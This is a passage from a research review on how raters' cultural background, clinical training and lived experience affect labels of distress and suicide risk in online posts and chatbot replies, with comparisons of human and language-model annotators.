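Psychologists had already studied a version of this question with faces and voices. Elfenbein and Ambady pooled the existing studies in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002). They found that people recognise emotions across cultures at better than chance, and do better still when the person expressing the emotion belongs to their own national, ethnic or regional group. This "in-group advantage" averaged about 9% and was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other. Members of majority groups were also worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them, which would matter to a developer whose annotators come mostly from the majority. One explanation is that groups show feelings in subtly different ways, called emotional "dialects", and that people read unfamiliar dialects less well.

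Later tests of this advantage disagree with each other. Laukka and Elfenbein pooled 37 studies of voices in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* and found the advantage again. In *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception from Dynamic Posed and Spontaneous Expressions*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) expected to find it in faces but did not. They showed 1,500 Dutch and Chinese adults short silent videos of Dutch and Chinese people expressing eight emotions, either by posing or while recalling a real event.

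With the posed clips, Dutch viewers were about five percentage points more accurate than Chinese viewers on Dutch faces, as the theory predicts, but they were also two points more accurate on Chinese faces. Both groups found the Chinese faces easier, so researchers who had tested only Chinese viewers would have mistaken this general difference for an effect of shared culture. A shared background may still have played some part, since the Dutch viewers' lead was larger on Dutch faces. The differences were smaller with the unposed clips. Cong and colleagues conclude that a fair test needs both groups to judge both kinds of face, a requirement the psychologist David Matsumoto had already set out in reply to the 2002 paper.

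Chatbot messages have no face or voice, so evidence from written text is more relevant. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts, some with images, from 123 social media users in the United States, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their posts expressed. Three annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race then labelled each post, as did three who differed from the author on at least two of these. Averaged across emotions, the matched annotators identified 29% of the emotions that authors had reported, and the others identified 24%. The difference was statistically significant, but both groups missed most of the reported emotions. The task was hard because many of the 27 emotions are similar.

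Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better overall than either group of annotators, but the matched annotators equalled or beat them on grief and sadness.

### Six communities rate their own posts

Aquilina and colleagues took posts from six Reddit forums, for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. None of the forums is mainly about mental health. The researchers had 321 paid participants make 9,587 judgments of 1,198 posts, aiming for four in-group and four out-group raters per post. In-group raters had the identity the forum is for. They also knew which forum the post came from, and those who did not already use it spent five to ten minutes browsing it first. Out-group raters saw only the post's title and text.

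Each rater chose between no distress, mild distress and "Moderate+" distress. If they saw any distress, they also said whether the author was seeking support. A post counts as Moderate+ if the author's distress disturbs their sleep or work, if they express hopelessness, or if they mention any suicidal thought. Someone who keeps waking at night in a panic therefore gets the same label as someone planning suicide, and the results can't show whether both groups of raters would distinguish between them. A rater who read the bereaved user's wish to be with their mother again as a wish to die would choose Moderate+, while a rater who read it as grief might choose a lower category.

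In-group raters saw at least mild distress 77.2% of the time and out-group raters 77.1%, but the two groups often disagreed about individual posts. When the researchers combined each group's ratings into one severity label per post, the two labels matched on 63% of posts. The out-group label was higher on 210 posts and lower on 231, so the differences almost cancelled out. Some of this disagreement does not come from background, because two panels of only four raters from the same community would also have disagreed about some posts. The study does not include that comparison.

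The main measure was how often a rater agreed with the community's own combined label on whether a post showed distress. In-group raters did so 82.3% of the time and out-group raters 80.5%, a difference of about two judgments in every 100. After adjusting for differences between posts and between raters, the odds of agreement were 18% higher for in-group raters (odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.39). On whether the author was seeking support, in-group and out-group raters matched the community's label about equally often (77.5% and 77.1%).

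The experiment did not ask posters how they felt, so it measures how consistently a community reads its own members' posts but not how accurately. In five of the six communities, in-group raters agreed with one another about severity slightly less than out-group raters did; the exception was the non-binary forum. A developer who hired one veteran to represent veterans would therefore get only one of several ways veterans read these posts.

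The screening test may have made the groups look more alike than they are. Before starting, participants labelled ten practice posts, and anyone who differed from the research team on more than three could not continue. The team had chosen posts that its own coders were confident about, so the test mostly kept out careless raters, but it may also have kept out people whose idea of distress differed from the team's.

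### How the choice of posts changes the result

Most of the 1,198 posts were not typical of their forums. Few ordinary posts on a parenting forum express distress, so the researchers searched for keywords related to mental health and asking for help, had a language model screen the results, and picked 160 posts per forum from what remained. They drew the other 40 per forum at random, before any searching. Only these 240 random posts indicate how readers label everyday writing, and the groups differed more on them.

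| Measure | All posts | Random posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that the in-group label put at no distress | 23.0% | 51.9% |
| Odds ratio for agreeing with the community's label, all six forums | 1.18 (1.01 to 1.39) | 1.32 (1.01 to 1.72) |
| Odds ratio for seeing distress in fathers' posts | 2.62 (1.18 to 5.83) | 7.34 (2.43 to 22.23) |
| Chance of seeing this much variation between forums if the group gap in seeing distress were the same in all of them | 7.7% | 0.3% |

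An odds ratio above 1 means that the figure was higher for in-group raters, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

Almost everyone reads posts with obvious distress words the same way, so a sample full of them hides differences between groups. Suppose two groups disagree about 20% of subtle posts but only 2% of blatant ones. In a sample that is half subtle and half blatant, they will disagree about 11% of posts. If a keyword search makes the sample 90% blatant, they will disagree about only 3.8%. A developer who uses messages found by keyword to check whether annotators from different backgrounds agree will likewise find little disagreement, because keyword searches tend to leave out the messages most likely to divide them, such as those that use an unfamiliar idiom.

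The two clearest contrasts in the random posts involve fathers and veterans, and they run in opposite directions. Fathers saw distress in other fathers' posts far more often than outsiders did. Veterans and outsiders differed mainly over whether a veteran was asking for support. Outsiders thought so 86.3% of the time, and veterans only 62.7%. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that this reflects military norms of self-reliance, so that outsiders see a request for help where veterans see a description of a problem.

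If fathers and veterans are right about their own communities, outsiders miss distress in fathers' messages and see requests that aren't there in veterans' messages. No single correction would fix both errors. Telling all annotators to be more alert would bring outsiders closer to the fathers' reading but could take them further from the veterans'.

The sizes of these effects are very uncertain, because each forum contributed only 40 random posts. The fathers' result remains statistically significant after correction for testing six communities, but the veterans' result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 cut-off, with a corrected p-value of 0.055. It is also unclear which communities gain most from in-group raters. Mothers and fathers had the largest advantage in agreeing with their community's label in the full sample, but non-binary raters had the largest in the random posts. The researchers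 therefore base their conclusions on the overall advantage and its variation between communities, and do not say which community it favours.

### What in-group raters read differently

To find out why the labels differed, Aquilina and colleagues read 60 posts on which the two groups disagreed strongly. Because they chose the posts for their strong disagreement, this sample can suggest reasons for it but can't show how common each reason is.

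In some posts, the writer hid distress behind toughness or humour. One veteran insisted that they were not in crisis and had been through worse, then described going to bed with clenched fists, unable to tell a heart attack from a spiral of post-traumatic stress. Veterans put the post in the top category, while outsiders called it mild. When a pregnant woman joked that the baby would burst out of her as in a horror film, mothers chose the top category and outsiders saw no distress. One participating veteran explained that veterans tend to hide their feelings, so much has to be "read between the lines".

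Raters gave some other posts lower distress ratings when the experience was familiar to them. A veteran vividly described how sudden fireworks around the Fourth of July made them feel close to losing touch with reality. Other veterans recognised this as something many of them face every year and rated the distress as mild, while outsiders put it in the top category. A non-binary author wrote of constant shame at not having "official" gender dysphoria. Outsiders again chose the top category, but non-binary raters, who recognised a common struggle, chose "none".

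Annotators from the same community as the poster can misjudge how serious a post is, because distress can be common in a community and still be serious. If many veterans feel every July that they are losing touch with reality, a veteran may correctly recognize such a post as typical but underestimate the distress it describes.

When a post described a terrible period and a later recovery, in-group raters tended to rate how the person was now, while outsiders gave more weight to the earlier period. Clinicians might have agreed with the outsiders on some of these posts, but the study included no clinicians.

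### Identity or information?

Unlike outsiders, in-group raters shared the identity of the post's author and knew where the post came from. A civilian who learned that the fireworks post came from a veterans' forum might also have read it differently. Separating the two explanations would take four groups of raters, with insiders and outsiders each split by whether they know the source. Aquilina and colleagues had only two of these groups, and they describe their result as an effect of the reading condition, not of identity.

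Out-group raters agreed with the community's label on distress 80.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for in-group raters who were new to the forum and 82.6% for those who already used it. Most of this small gain was between the out-group raters and the in-group newcomers, and the two in-group figures are too close to tell apart statistically. Long experience of the forum therefore does not seem to explain the gain, but the result fits either of the other explanations.

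If the information annotators have explains most of the difference in their labels, the easiest remedy is to give them more context about each message, such as the writer's country or what they said earlier in the conversation. If the difference comes mostly from annotators' identity, the developer has to recruit different annotators. A forum's name can identify a writer's community, but chatbot users rarely mention theirs, so developers could only provide the context that users had chosen to reveal.

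Cong and colleagues' work on faces points to another gap. Aquilina and colleagues recruited veterans to rate veterans' posts, but not anyone else's. Veterans may see fewer requests for support in everyone's writing, and fathers may see more distress in everyone's. If so, the contrasts would reflect each group's general rating habits rather than any special understanding of their own community. Their labels would still differ from other people's, so a developer would still have to decide whose to use.

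### Language models and the same posts

Developers increasingly use language models to label messages, so Aquilina and colleagues had several of them label the posts. Three were open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Ministral-3-8B and Olmo-3-7B. The others were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their developers have since released newer models, and the results may not hold for those. The table shows how often each model rated a post's severity above or below the community's own label. For the open-weight models, it gives results for the versions trained to reason before answering.

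| Reader | Rated too high | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Out-group raters, combined | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 23.2% | 14.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 33.4% | 7.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 42.5% | 3.8% |

Most of the models overestimated mild distress. When a community's label was none or mild, the open-weight models were right less than half the time, and most of their mistakes were false alarms. GPT-5 made both kinds of error, which is why it looks balanced in the table. It saw distress in about half of the posts that the community had labelled as having none, and rated 39% of the most serious posts too low. Giving it more time to reason raised the second figure to 47% and did not reduce the first. Claude Opus 4 tended to underestimate distress. It found distress in only 21.5% of the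 posts labelled none, and rated a third of the mild ones as having none.

The keyword search explains some of the over-reading, since it favoured posts full of emotional language. On the random posts, Gemini's over-reading rate fell from 28.5% to 19.4%. The direction of error stayed the same for Gemini and the open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4 still rated 30% of the random posts too low.

The models also overrated 64% to 89% of the posts that human outsiders had rated too high, depending on the model, but underrated only 13% to 41% of the posts that outsiders had rated too low. The outsiders' own errors were nearly symmetrical, so the models were not simply reading as outsiders do. A developer who replaced out-group annotators with one of these models would therefore have kept most of the annotators' false alarms and avoided many of their misses.

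Even so, the better models agreed with the community about as well as its own members did. Averaged over the three severity levels, GPT-5's F1 score was 0.615 against the in-group label, while a typical in-group rater scored 0.567 against the label of the other in-group raters. Models can therefore misuse the scale by over-reading and still agree fairly well overall.

The researchers also tried telling the open-weight models which forum a post came from, asking them to judge as a member of that community, and showing them examples that the community had labelled. This reduced total error in five of the six forums, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points. It worked largely by making the models less likely to flag distress, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more distress. On the women's forum, the share of posts rated too low rose from 8% to 17%. On the men's forum, the new misses outnumbered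 the false alarms avoided, so total error rose.

The Qwen model's written reasoning suggests how this happened, although such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. One woman wrote of an "existential crisis" because her partners said they did not feel needed. Without context, the model treated the phrase as a sign of serious illness and chose the top category. With examples from the forum, it treated the post as a request for practical advice and chose mild, which was the community's label. But matching posts to the nearest example also led it to dismiss others whose authors were in real distress.

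This is a poor tradeoff for crisis detection unless the developer knows how many misses come with the improvement. A single accuracy figure would have shown improvement on the women's forum even though the share of under-rated posts doubled.

### Raters in different countries

The larger data sets on raters' backgrounds concern the safety of chatbot replies and other content, not the writer's state of mind. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential one, built from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. A separate American pool judged another 350, with 104 ratings for each after the researchers removed careless raters. Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item. A conversation counted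 as unsafe for a rater who objected to it on any of several grounds, including harm, bias and misinformation.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed these ratings in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. In one conversation, a user mentioned lynching and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Among American raters, 70% of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The gap was not that large across the conversations as a whole, where neither race nor gender clearly predicted ratings on its own.

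Combinations of race and gender did matter. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to object to a conversation, while East Asian women were less likely to. An analysis that grouped both as "Asian women" could have missed these differences because they would partly cancel out. Age also mattered on its own.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tested whether a rater's country helps predict their ratings once age, gender and ethnicity are known. They searched more than a thousand records and found only eight data sets that reported both country and demographics, including the larger part of DICES. They sorted raters into cultural zones, which group countries by their answers to a long-running international survey of values. In six of the eight data sets, a rater's zone helped predict their ratings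 even after accounting for the demographic factors.

However, accounting for raters' zone reduced the unexplained variation between them by only about 5% on average, so most of the differences between raters lay within zones. Two raters from the same country could easily disagree more than the average raters from two different countries.

A small average effect can still decide the label of particular items. Saakyan and colleagues looked for items that the raters from one broad cultural group would call unsafe while everyone else would call them safe. They first estimated, for each group q, the probability H(q) that a majority of its members would call the item unsafe. With two groups, the chance that only the first would object is

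S = H(1) × (1 − H(2))

and they counted an item as culturally sensitive if S was above 0.5. For example, if there is a 70% chance that most Indian raters would object and a 20% chance that most American raters would, S is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the item counts. By this test, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive in most of the data sets. In DICES it was 13.1%, or 130 conversations, and in 107 of those only the Indian raters objected. An American rater pool would probably have passed all 107 as safe.

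The 10% figure depends on a low threshold. As the example shows, an item can count even when there is considerable doubt about what either group thinks. When Saakyan and colleagues required S to be above 0.7, the share fell to about 3%. The figures are only suggestive for crisis labels, because the eight data sets record how unsafe, offensive, stereotyped or hateful raters found some content, not whether they thought the writer was in danger.

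Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied emotion more directly in *CULEMO*, but their task was less like labelling messages. They described 400 everyday events to people in six countries, in the local language, and asked how they would feel. At least five people in each country answered each question, and the most common answer became that country's label. Pairs of countries gave the same label to between 29% of events (Germany and India) and 55% (the United Arab Emirates with either Ethiopia or Germany). With so few people per question, two panels from the same country would also have differed on some events.

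The participants described their own reactions rather than judging someone else's. People in the United States said they would feel angry if their parents arranged a marriage for them without asking, while the most common answer in India was "neutral". An Indian annotator who would feel neutral could still recognise that the writer of a message dreads such a marriage.

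## Who labels better: clinicians, local speakers or people with lived experience?

No known study has had clinicians, local speakers and people with lived experience label the same crisis messages and then checked the labels against how the writers were actually doing. Clinicians have the best evidence in their favour for grading the severity of messages. They agree with each other much less about whether a chatbot's reply is good, which is the judgment that preference data record. Clinicians who agree closely have often shared a workplace or used a very detailed form. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the United States.

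### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts give consistent ratings. Four language models each answered 90 invented messages about mental health. Three certified psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, spent 90 minutes together discussing the rating scales and practising on examples. Working alone, each then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

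The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

ICC = V(replies) / (V(replies) + V(raters) + V(error))

V(raters) is the variation that comes from some raters scoring consistently higher than others, and V(error) is the remaining disagreement. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The ICCs for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.223–0.556, still below the 0.60 that counts as good.

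In interviews afterwards, the three psychiatrists described different ways of judging the replies. One put safety first and asked "could this hurt someone?" about every reply. Another cared most about engagement, or whether the reply would lead the person to seek help. The third stressed cultural context, since a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. The table gives each psychiatrist's average score.

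| Factor | ICC | Safety-first | Engagement | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
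| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Suppose the bereaved user says they want to be with their mother again, and a chatbot replies with brief condolences and a helpline number. The safety-first psychiatrist would probably pass the reply because it does no harm. The engagement-minded psychiatrist might mark it down for being so cold that the user would close the chat. The third might object that the chatbot has no information about whether this user would ever phone a stranger, or whom they would turn to instead.

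The psychiatrists differed most over boundaries, the factor for how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits. The cultural psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, explaining that a high score required a reminder that the reply came from an AI and not a professional. The safety-first psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy. The study's rubric requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, so the cultural psychiatrist was arguably just following it more closely. Jafari and colleagues see the disagreement as a conflict of values that no further training could settle, but pointing to that line in the rubric might have settled part of it.

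The printed rubric defines a harm score of 5 as no foreseeable harm. By that definition, the cultural psychiatrist considered the replies less dangerous than the other two psychiatrists did, though often inadequate. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret higher scores as more harm. The rubric's direction is more plausible, since otherwise all three psychiatrists would have judged nearly every reply to be very harmful.

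The low ICCs for harm also exaggerate the disagreement. Most replies scored near the top of the scale, so V(replies) is small, which lowers the ICC even if the raters' scores are close together. For example, if the two kinds of disagreement add up to 0.3, the ICC is 0.75 when V(replies) is 0.9 but only 0.25 when it is 0.1.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the scores for each reply typically lay from their average. They describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, but the spread was marginally wider for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602 points. Suicidal ideation came next at 0.598 and self-harm at 0.566, while replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had the smallest spread, 0.461. These differences are small on a five-point scale, but seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

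The study had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so it can't show how common the approaches are or separate them from personal habits such as generous marking. It does show that three qualified people can follow the same instructions and produce very different training data.

### Why other clinicians agreed more

Psychiatrists have also come close to perfect agreement. Krishnan and colleagues tested their four-level severity rubric with three psychiatrists from one hospital department, one of whom wrote it. The three labelled the same 20 Reddit posts separately, without a practice round. Their kappas ranged from 0.938 to 0.957. Each pair differed on only two or three posts, never by more than one level.

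The researchers claim only that clinicians other than the author can understand the rubric. They used a form of kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their distance, so confusing two neighbouring levels counts a ninth as much as confusing the top level with the bottom. A random 20 posts from their collection would also include only about two at the Ideation level, where a message like the bereaved user's belongs, so the check provides little evidence about passive ideation.

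The contrast with Jafari and colleagues may arise because the severity of a text is easier to rate than the quality of a reply. A rater can point to the sentence where someone describes a plan, but the quality of a reply depends on what its reader does next. *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) offers some support. Four American specialists in suicide assessment, with quite different jobs, rated the risk of 245 Reddit users from their posts. Their average agreement was 0.812 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

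However, severity can be hard to rate. *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment across health professionals*, the protocol for a planned study, describes an earlier experiment with written case descriptions. Trained psychotherapists and psychology students both showed poor agreement about suicide risk, and had more trouble with "moderate" risk than with "low" or "high". Crisis forums and keyword searches supply many clear-cut cases, so annotators probably agree less on everyday chatbot messages than on material from those sources.

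Another explanation is that people with similar training and workplaces learn to judge alike. Results from VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, suggest how much preparation matters. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that clinicians using an early rubric agreed only 48% of the time on how well a chatbot detected risk and 36% of the time on whether it acted appropriately. In a later trial, which Bentley (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians who all worked for the company Spring Health trained together, filled in a 30-item form for each of 90 simulated conversations, and received feedback along the way. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

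That result weakens but doesn't refute the argument that clinicians' approaches differ too much for them to agree about replies. A detailed form can also produce agreement by leaving raters no room to apply their own approach. The clinicians still disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. Their most common disagreement (63 of 229) was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The rubric makes such splits more likely because a single failed item can put a reply in the worst category. Bentley also warns that a shared employer, with its own culture and rules for managing risk, may have inflated the agreement.

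In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three licensed clinicians read chatbot replies to 75 invented crisis conversations in English and decided whether each reply met criteria that other clinicians had written. Pairs of raters agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a reply included a disclaimer and 89.5% on whether it gave suitable crisis resources. Of the seven dimensions, they agreed least on "identification", whether the reply recognised the user's distress, at 75.1%.

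Rein and colleagues concluded by elimination that the raters disagreed because nobody had told them whether a reply must name the distress or could show recognition by acting on it. If a chatbot asks the bereaved user who could stay with them tonight, for example, it acts as if it recognises a danger without mentioning one, and clinicians could disagree about whether it identified the risk. Subtle messages did not explain the disagreement, because agreement was slightly higher when the user only implied distress (79.3%) than when they stated it (74.0%). Criteria that quoted the user's own words did no better than those that did not.

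The same three clinicians also rated how safe each turn of a conversation was, but their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of about 0.03, and Rein and colleagues discarded those ratings. The same experts can therefore appear reliable or unreliable depending on the question. They agree more on whether something is present in a reply than on whether it was done well enough.

### Agreement and validity

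Raters agree when they give the same label, but the label is valid only if it is right, which for a crisis label means that the writer really was suicidal or in acute distress. For example, three psychiatrists could all mistake an unfamiliar idiom for a heart complaint and agree perfectly on the wrong label.

Some common procedures raise agreement without testing validity. *Reading Between the Signs* (2025), a study of adolescents' posts, had two annotators label 100 posts, and they reached a kappa of 0.66. They discussed their disagreements until the kappa was 1.00, and then one of them labelled the remaining posts alone. *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter* discarded every tweet on which fewer than three in four annotators agreed. This removes the messages that people read differently, including any that divide readers by culture.

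In *A comparative analysis of machine learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning models*, three experts labelled posts in Amharic and English using a standard built around suicidal keywords, though they were also supposed to consider context. They reached a kappa of 0.93. But the researchers did not record how many suicidal posts contained none of the keywords, so the kappa can't show whether the experts recognised those posts as reliably as posts with keywords.

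The validity of labels is hard to test because the text often doesn't show whether the writer is suicidal. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) cites a meta-analysis estimating that only 46.3% of people with suicidal thoughts disclose them. Even trained clinicians have predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance, according to the protocol on structured assessment. A data set could instead judge labels against the writer's own account or a clinical interview soon after the message, but both are expensive and raise problems of consent.

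Designers choose how suicidal each simulated user should be, so clinicians' ratings can be checked, at least roughly, against the intended level. In Bentley's study, the ratings matched that level 71.6% of the time, and 53 of the 59 that didn't match were too low. The clinicians may have missed signs of risk, or the language model playing the user may have failed to express them. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the clinicians rated the model's way of communicating as only somewhat realistic.

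### Clinicians and speakers who share the writer's country

A clinician who practises where the writer lives should know both the clinical signs and the local idioms. Such clinicians can agree with one another. For *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, a medical doctor and a psychiatry professor labelled Korean suicide-related content, and a second professor joined them to settle disputes. The first two reached a kappa of 0.77 after two phases, during which the annotators' comments helped refine the task description. They were judging how harmful the content was, not the danger to its author. No known study has given the same messages to local and foreign clinicians, so the local clinicians' expected advantage remains an inference. Psychiatric training may also narrow that advantage, because psychiatrists in Seoul and Boston learn similar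 diagnostic categories, and the one in Seoul may read a message more as the one in Boston would than as the writer's neighbours would.

The time and expense of recruiting clinicians help to explain why developers so often recruit in their own country. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health, used 12 clinicians, all based in the United States. Over 100 people applied through an open posting. The team interviewed 19 and hired seven after a paid trial, and the other five came through earlier collaborations. Repeating that process in 20 countries would be slow, and OpenAI's network of clinicians from 60 countries is unusual. Labelling also takes time that clinicians could spend with patients, and Shing and colleagues noted in 2018 that nearly 124 million Americans lived in areas short of mental health providers.

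Speakers without clinical training are easier to find. In *Rethinking Suicidal Ideation Detection*, Dzafic, Kavut and Bayram (2025) built a data set of 7,874 posts from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site, because they thought translated English data would lose cultural and linguistic nuances. Two researchers labelled each post "positive" if it contained suicidal thoughts, "mixed" if it contained them but also discouraged suicide, "negative" if it only opposed suicide, and "other" if it was neutral or off topic.

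The two researchers chose the same label for only 54% of posts. Many disagreements were minor, such as "positive" against "mixed". For 1,335 posts, or 17%, they disagreed about whether suicidal thoughts were present at all, and an expert decided. The expert sided with one of the researchers on all but 231 of these. Training does not always produce much closer agreement. Dzafic and colleagues mention an English data set in which four psychiatrists, using five levels, agreed 73% of the time. The tasks differ too much to rank the groups by these two percentages.

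How much raters from the same country agree can also vary widely between countries. In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had bilingual raters in six Asian countries and territories judge whether chatbot replies to questions about images were safe and culturally appropriate. One question was whether to give someone a clock, which in Chinese-speaking places suggests a funeral. Alpha was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between about 0.35 and 0.65 in Taiwan, Pakistan and India. Pay alone can't explain the difference, because the high-agreement and low-agreement places both included some that used paid workers from outside companies (Singapore and India) and some that relied on volunteers (Bangladesh, Taiwan and Pakistan).

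In Korea, raters agreed closely on English prompts (above 0.9) but much less on Korean ones (about 0.5). Korean prompts may carry shades of politeness and implication that readers interpret differently. The gap may also reflect who the raters were, because a vendor supplied the raters for the English prompts, while those for the Korean prompts were the project's own researchers, mostly graduate students. None of these judgments concerned suicide, but like the small in-group advantage in the Reddit experiment, they are a reason not to expect too much from shared background alone.

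### People who have been suicidal

People who have been suicidal know firsthand what clinicians see only from outside, such as how someone hides a plan or sounds cheerful after making one. No known study has compared their crisis labels with those of other annotators. Roberts (2026), reporting on the involvement of people with lived experience in suicide prevention in the United Kingdom and Australia, found that people in the field regard it as essential but have little practical guidance on doing it well and safely.

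So far, people with lived experience have advised on rubrics more than they have applied them. VERA-MH's developers collected comments on its rubric from people who had experienced mental illness or suicidal thoughts, among others. All six raters in Bentley's study were clinicians. Advising on a rubric takes much less time than labelling and exposes the adviser to far fewer distressing conversations.

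The case for using people with lived experience as raters rests largely on those who never disclose their suicidal thoughts. If more than half of people with such thoughts tell no one, clinicians learn mostly from the rest. Someone who once concealed suicidal thoughts may recognise a half-hidden sign. In the example of the bereaved user, they might know whether they had said "tired" themselves when they meant something worse.

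Experience can also mislead. Veterans in the Reddit experiment sometimes rated distress as mild because they saw it so often, and a person who has lived with suicidal thoughts for years might also underrate passive ideation. Another might read their own crisis into messages that are only sad. Experience of suicide also doesn't teach someone about another culture, so an American survivor may misread *dusukasi* as easily as an American psychiatrist.

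Jafari and colleagues expect that patients, caregivers and peer supporters would add to the disagreement among raters. That disagreement is a bigger drawback when choosing a single label for each message than when identifying ambiguous messages.

The possible harm to raters who have been suicidal is the strongest reason for caution in recruiting them. Reading crisis messages repeatedly could bring back suicidal thoughts. Not everyone with this history is fragile, and some clinicians have it too. But a project that recruits people because they have been suicidal has a particular duty to let them stop without losing pay and to provide support without waiting for them to ask.

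### Outsourced data workers

Many data sets rely on workers who do small tasks through an online platform or a contractor. Shing and colleagues compared such workers with their four specialists. The workers had good records on the platform and had given the same labels as the researchers on seven clear examples. They agreed with one another less than the specialists did, with an alpha of 0.554 against 0.812.

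The workers' combined label matched the specialists' combined label for 123 of the 245 users. Most of the workers' errors were false alarms, with 84 labels too high and 38 too low. False alarms matter less if a team checks every flag by hand than if a chatbot ends every flagged conversation. Of the 44 users whom the specialists considered at severe risk, the workers put 34 in the same category, eight in the one below, and two at low or no risk. The specialists' labels were the best standard the study had, but they don't prove anyone's actual risk.

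Shing and colleagues suggest that the workers had less training and felt less committed to the task. The team wanted labels for 1,097 users, but workers stopped taking on the task at 934, perhaps because too little paid work remained to justify reading the long instructions.

Contractors can train annotators more thoroughly. *RSD-15K* (2025), a large set of English posts labelled for suicide risk, used three annotators who knew some psychology and were fluent in English. They had to reach 95% accuracy in training before starting the main work, a policy that the project says guarantees quality "in a low cost". That accuracy can only mean agreement with the project's existing answers, so the training passes on any misreadings in them. Fluency in English is also a weak test of cultural knowledge, because a fluent reader can still miss what a Dhaka resident means by "tension".

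The work may harm the people who do it. Two companies that supplied raters for the Asian project described their safeguards to Parrish and colleagues. Welo Data says it asks workers to opt in to sensitive material, lets them withdraw, limits their hours and runs a confidential 24-hour helpline. DesiCrew says it assesses candidates' resilience in interviews, limits screen time, rotates tasks and employs counsellors. The project did not measure how the raters fared.

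Clinicians read the same material under better conditions than data workers. Rein and colleagues' contributors could decline any task and had access to support, and Bentley's raters could use their employer's mental health services. The two psychiatrists who helped Krishnan and colleagues were unpaid, but they had only 20 posts to read and could stop at any time. A data worker who depends on the income may find it harder to refuse a distressing batch, even if the contract allows it.

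### Language models as annotators

Language models cost far less per label than any human group, and they spare people from having to read the conversations. Rein and colleagues used three models as judges to score 25 chatbots' replies to 718 conversations three times, for a total of 161,550 assessments, whereas the clinicians covered 75 conversations. The models' majority verdict agreed with individual clinicians at a kappa of 0.732, compared with 0.640 among the clinicians themselves.

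The models are not necessarily more expert than the clinicians. Taking the majority of three ratings cancels out some of the random error that remains in a single clinician's rating, which favours the models. The researchers also chose their panel as the best of 455 combinations, but this made little difference, since agreement was still 0.726 on conversations they had not used to choose it.

In Bentley's study, four models applied the clinicians' form and agreed with their majority ratings at an alpha between 0.77 and 0.82. They were weaker at finding the worst replies, identifying between 82 and 90 of the 106 ratings that the clinicians had put at "high potential for harm". An earlier judge for the same test was far too generous. It rated 88% of chatbot behaviour as best practice, compared with 46% for the clinicians, and never gave the lowest rating. The later version also had a different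 rubric and more detailed instructions, so the improvement may not come from better models alone.

Each of Bentley's model judges also agreed with itself over five runs, at an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98, so running a judge again would rarely expose an idiom that it misreads. Both tests were in English and took American clinicians as the standard, so a judge that passes them labels English text as those clinicians do. Parrish and colleagues note that earlier studies found low agreement between models and human raters in languages with less training data.

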